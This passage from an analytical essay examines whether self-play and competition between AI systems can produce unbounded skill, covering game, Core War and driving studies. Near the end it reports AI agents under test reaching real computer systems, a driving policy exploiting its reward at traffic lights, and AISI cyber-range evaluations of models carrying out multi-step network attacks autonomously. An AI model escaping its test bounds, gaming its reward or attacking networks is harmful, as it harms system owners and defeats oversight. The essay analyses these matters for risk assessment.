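It's also unclear how much the regret estimate contributed to the gains. On the two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, estimated regret was negative for long stretches because the hints misled the agent, yet both models improved by more than 5 points. The documents and the difficulty target probably account for much of that improvement. Several comparisons also change more than one thing at a time. The GPT-5.5 version, for example, has a different designer, a fixed set of games and no memory.

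Because Python can express any computable environment, the designer has no fixed list of parts to run out of. Liu, Yu and colleagues still list the designer's ability as a limit, since it cannot write environments more complex than its underlying model can express. The gain over the untrained model grew from 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.1 at 30 billion, which is consistent with both this limit and the case for capacity growth.

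### Models and programs that fight each other

In the slides for their ICML talk, titled *Position* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues call this kind of training "Not Real Self-Play", arguing that it is not zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium and resembles an automatic curriculum more than a contest. This is too sweeping for SPADE, whose equilibria Liu, Yu and colleagues analyse. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that at certain equilibria the agent plays every valid environment perfectly without hints. A proposer still differs from an opponent, because it gets no reward if it beats the solver every time.

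SPIRAL (2025) trains language models against themselves on zero-sum text games, including tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards and one round of betting. The paper reports that the models also improved at mathematics. The games leave very little room for skill. A Kuhn poker player faces only six different situations with two choices in each, which allows 64 deterministic strategies, and the equilibrium has been known since 1950. Independent runs that learn the game well must therefore end up playing much alike. The transfer to mathematics is the more interesting result, and the most likely explanation is that the games strengthen reasoning habits the model already had from pretraining.

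Kuhn poker is also slightly unfair, because the player who moves first loses 1/18 of a chip per game on average even with perfect play. SPIRAL therefore compares each player's results with those of others in the same seat, and SPADE uses the same method to balance its designer and its agent.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), from Sakana AI and MIT, explores a much larger space of strategies. It uses Core War, a 1980s programming game that helped inspire Tierra. Two programs share a block of simulated memory, take turns executing instructions and try to make each other crash. A language model writes and revises the programs. In each round, it has to produce one that defeats all its predecessors, to guard against cycling.

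Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written programs that they had not met during evolution. This is global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense. Programs from independent runs also behaved more and more alike, though their source code did not converge in the same way.

The convergence could mean that Core War rewards one general style of play, as the spinning-top picture would predict for strong strategies. It could also come from the language model's biases, which would pull every run in the same direction. The lack of similar code somewhat favours the first explanation, because similar code would be the most obvious sign of shared biases. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated language models would be a better test.

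## Does competition give unlimited skill in conflict?

Self-play has produced superhuman players of several games, so some people expect competing AI systems to become ever more skilled at conflict in general, including war, bargaining and politics. *An observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a strong version of this claim. The quoted writer argues that children find one another's company challenging and that equally matched superintelligences would too, so the way to succeed at self-play is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". The argument needs four premises:

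1. Whenever one side improves, the other faces a new problem.
2. Solving that problem takes new skill.
3. Such problems never run out.
4. The skill also works against opponents outside the simulator.

### A new problem for the other side

*TerraZero* (2026), a paper on training driving policies in simulated traffic, applies the first premise to driving. As the policy improves, so do the cars around it.

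Training against better opponents does not always produce a better policy, though. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one policy to drive a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and four others by self-play, in which the policy being trained also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 across six tests. They showed no consistent advantage over the single-car policy, although they had trained for twice as many updates.

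The tests may have been too easy to reward better interaction. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that a program that follows its lane and checks for collisions nearly solves one of the most widely used driving benchmarks. The first premise seems sound for close contests in which both sides keep learning. It fails when one side gets so far ahead that the other learns nothing, or when the contest cycles back to old problems instead of creating new ones.

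### Whether the answer takes new skill

When an opponent adapts, easy methods stop working, which is how the seekers in hide-and-seek came to surf on boxes. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, mentions multi-agent autocurricula as one feature that might steer a model towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but most of his essay is about why this may be difficult.

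Ngo contrasts the *easy paths hypothesis*, that many training environments would lead a model to general intelligence, with the *hard paths hypothesis*, that such environments are rare and most models get stuck with narrow skills. His main evidence for hard paths is that chess, Go and StarCraft turned out to need less general intelligence than people had expected. Training on each game produced agents whose abilities are useful only in that game. Training scores a model on particular tasks, so it has no principled way to favour a solution that would also work elsewhere.

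Ngo argues that although humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment, this doesn't show that such histories are common. Only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that their own history was sufficient. He also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans, with no added weight or energy use, and letting them evolve for a hundred million years in their present bodies. He expects most species to get better at what they already do and few to reach advanced mathematics, because some are too solitary to need language and others can't use complex tools. Some might quickly learn to exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would hardly help them, and competition would then stop producing new skill.

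Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much environments matter. One said that a lack of good simulators had never been what kept people from solving Go. Others cited the language model GPT-3, which had gained a wide range of abilities just by learning to predict text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 made the environment seem less important than he had thought, but he asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms ten years ahead would know what to train on. The high price of new training tasks, which Barber and Denain documented, partly supports him.

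Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is also doubtful about self-play as a general method. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play had interested him because it could create models with computing power and no data. But he called the traditional form, in which agents compete, "too narrow", and said it was only good for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing".

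Learning mainly how to beat opponents is a limitation for most purposes, but the argument for unlimited skill in conflict is about those skills. An agent doesn't need to do mathematics to be a dangerous opponent. However, "conflict" covers many activities with little in common, so the new skills that competition produces may be limited to one kind of contest, as fort-building was in hide-and-seek.

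### Whether the problems run out

The third premise is false for fixed games, which have a ceiling on skill. Jones's Hex agents reached that ceiling on small boards. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown* episode, Brown, who built some of the strongest poker programs, stresses that a player at the ceiling of a finite two-player zero-sum game is guaranteed not to lose on average.

A defender of the third premise can reply that real conflicts are not finite games with fixed rules. Someone can invent a weapon, form an alliance or pass a law, and each adds new strategies. This reply is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for the fourth premise. Brown's guarantee holds against every opponent, including strangers, but only in two-player zero-sum games. With more players, or with partly shared interests, an equilibrium strategy may be good only if the others play the same equilibrium.

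In a small bargaining game, two agents divide ten coins by each naming an amount at the same time. If the amounts add up to ten or less, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Any two amounts that add up to exactly ten form a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by asking for more or less. Suppose one pair of agents learns to split the coins 7 and 3, and a separately trained pair learns to split them 5 and 5. If the agent that asks for 7 meets one that asks for 5, they ask for 12 coins in total and neither gets anything. More training within each pair would not reveal this problem.

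The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory and must cooperate to win it, is a real example. Researchers trained an agent entirely by self-play on the version without talking. An agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of the self-play agent. But when one copy played with six agents trained on human games, the self-play agent underperformed. It seems to have learned a strategy that works only when most of the other players use it too.

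Self-play can succeed without a guarantee. Brown's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, which the two-player theorem does not cover. Even in two-player games, the guarantee applies only to the optimal strategy, not to a trained program that falls short of it, as KataGo's losses to much weaker adversaries show. Still, the two premises are in tension, because the contests in which skill is theoretically guaranteed to carry over to unfamiliar opponents are the ones in which skill has a ceiling.

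### A driver trained only by self-play

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on one of eight maps and gives each a series of places to reach. The same network controls them all, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

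An agent gains reward when it reaches its goals and loses reward when it crashes, leaves its lane, runs a red light or brakes too sharply. The simulator varies the weight of each term from agent to agent, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against traffic. Each agent knows its own weights but not the others', so it has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

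A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs less than $8,000.

New skills kept appearing late in the run. In one test, a blocked road forces several lanes of cars to merge into one:

| Simulated steps of training | What happened at the blocked road |
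|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Cars began to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged |
| 100 billion | Every car got through reliably |

The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks it had not trained on. The benchmarks used unfamiliar maps, including maps of real cities, and traffic controlled by other programs. The policy outperformed the best previous system on each benchmark, even though those systems were specialists.

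Its scores on all three benchmarks eventually levelled off, but the team attributes most of the remaining errors to the benchmarks. In one of them, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because the scenario began with a collision or another car swerved into the policy's car. If the team is right, the benchmarks could no longer measure improvement, so we can't tell from the scores whether the policy had stopped learning.

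In a test where the policy shared the road only with copies of itself, all set to put safety first, it drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but this comparison needs care because the test shows how well the policy drives among copies of itself. The three benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also stress that all their work took place in simulation and largely left out perception, the task of working out from sensors what is on the road.

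Later studies suggest that the variety of drivers mattered as much as self-play. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play with fixed rewards and tested them in 1,000 difficult scenes from real traffic. The policies almost never caused a collision when the same kind of policy drove the other cars, but they caused about ten times as many when the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule-based program, drove them. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. A self-play policy's overall benchmark score was 59.5 points among cars driven by the same kind of policy, 46.7 among rule-based cars and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded human drives. It still did better in these scenes than the other standard planners tested.

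They credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing this gap. If they are right, part of the transfer came from people's decisions about how much the simulated drivers should differ, and competition alone would not have produced that part.

A small amount of human data may have a similar effect. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, which would work well in a simulator full of copies that do the same. They trained one group of policies by pure self-play and penalised another for straying too far from a model of human driving. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate of collisions that the policy caused among replayed human drivers fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. The replayed cars don't react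 to the policy, so this test only approximates driving among people.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in the team's own tests but fell short of Gigaflow on standard benchmarks. The team says the likely reasons include that the policies ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate, which would be an especially bad habit in a conflict.

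### Why driving is the easier case

Driving involves some conflict, for example over who goes first at a junction. But drivers also have a strong shared interest in not crashing. Several other features make it unusually easy to simulate:

| What a simulator needs | Driving | War, bargaining and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | Physics and traffic law change little | The parties can change the rules as they go |
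| A short list of actions | Steer, brake and accelerate | Anything a person can say, build, promise or threaten |
| A clear result | The car arrives safely or it doesn't, usually within minutes | People may disagree about who won, even years later |
| Predictable co-players | Most drivers want to avoid a crash | An opponent may lie and look for weaknesses |
| Records to check against | Hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes | Few comparable cases |

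The opponent's motives matter most. Every simulator is wrong about something, but a driving policy may never meet a situation in which the error matters, because nobody on the road is looking for one. An enemy would look for those situations. If a military simulator assumes that radio links always work, agents trained in it might learn to depend on constant contact between units, and a real opponent would start by jamming the radio. Similarly, KataGo's ring weakness hardly affected its results until an adversary was trained to find it.

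David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, acknowledge the broader problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that earlier reinforcement-learning agents did not make the leap to reality from simulation, with its "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards". They still expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. This offers some support for the fourth premise, if agents can get enough experience outside simulators.

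### The price of experience

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) estimates that self-play needs billions of steps to match or surpass human performance. That many steps is feasible in a fast simulator but often not in the real world, where episodes can't be sped up.

If a company let an agent conduct 1,000 real negotiations at a time, each lasting a week, the agent would complete 52,000 a year. OpenAI's hiders needed about 25 million episodes to build their first forts. At this rate, 25 million negotiations would take about 480 years.

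Real episodes also change the conditions for later ones. A simulator can restart a game from the same position a million times, but a negotiator who has bluffed once faces people who remember it. Some failures end the learning altogether, so a government cannot learn to manage nuclear crises by repeatedly failing at them. Opponents also change, so lessons from ten years ago may no longer apply.

Some methods make this training less demanding. Language models can negotiate with each other millions of times, although they may learn habits that work only with each other, as the agents dividing coins did. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation learning so that self-play needs less experience.

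Prior knowledge can reduce training far more. It let the pretrained model in *AgentGarten* learn to use a ramp in a tiny fraction of the games OpenAI's agents needed. Cornelisse and colleagues' half-hour of human driving had a similar effect on safety. These shortcuts make skill in real conflict more likely, but they weaken the case that competition produces it, because much of the skill then comes from records of what people have already done.

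### Why a plateau is weak reassurance

Skill in a fixed game has a ceiling, many learners plateau well below it, and experience of real conflict is hard to get. These are reasons to doubt that self-play alone will soon produce a superhuman general or diplomat. They also give some support to the stronger claim that competing AI systems will never become dangerously good at conflict.

But a ceiling can be far above human ability. By the Elo formula, a program that stopped improving 1,000 points above the best human would lose to that person only about one game in 300. Further improvement would make little difference to a human opponent.

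Skill at conflict can also come from sources other than competition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help, using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the model starts with access to one part of it. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

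In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

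These are language models, so their training began with a huge amount of human text and code. Developers then typically train such models further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. Competition may have played some part in that stage, since Sutskever told Patel that he believes developers use related adversarial methods. In one, a second model has an incentive to find mistakes in the first model's work. AISI tests finished models, so its scores can't separate the effects of these stages. But pretraining alone makes their training very different from that of agents that start with random networks and learn only from each other. A plateau in hide-and-seek or XLand is therefore poor evidence about what these models will be able to do.

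The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. The scores therefore measure skill at attacking a network that no one is actively defending. A defender who noticed the attack at step 5 could change passwords or disconnect machines, which would change the remaining 27 steps. The tests don't measure whether the models could adapt.

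Finally, a plateau lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Developers can change those conditions by adding objects and rules, as DeepMind did in XLand 2.0, by having a model write new environments, as in SPADE, or by training a larger model, which might get past the stalls seen in language-model self-play. A test environment can also turn out to be larger than its designers intended, as when AI agents under test reached real computer systems in 2026.
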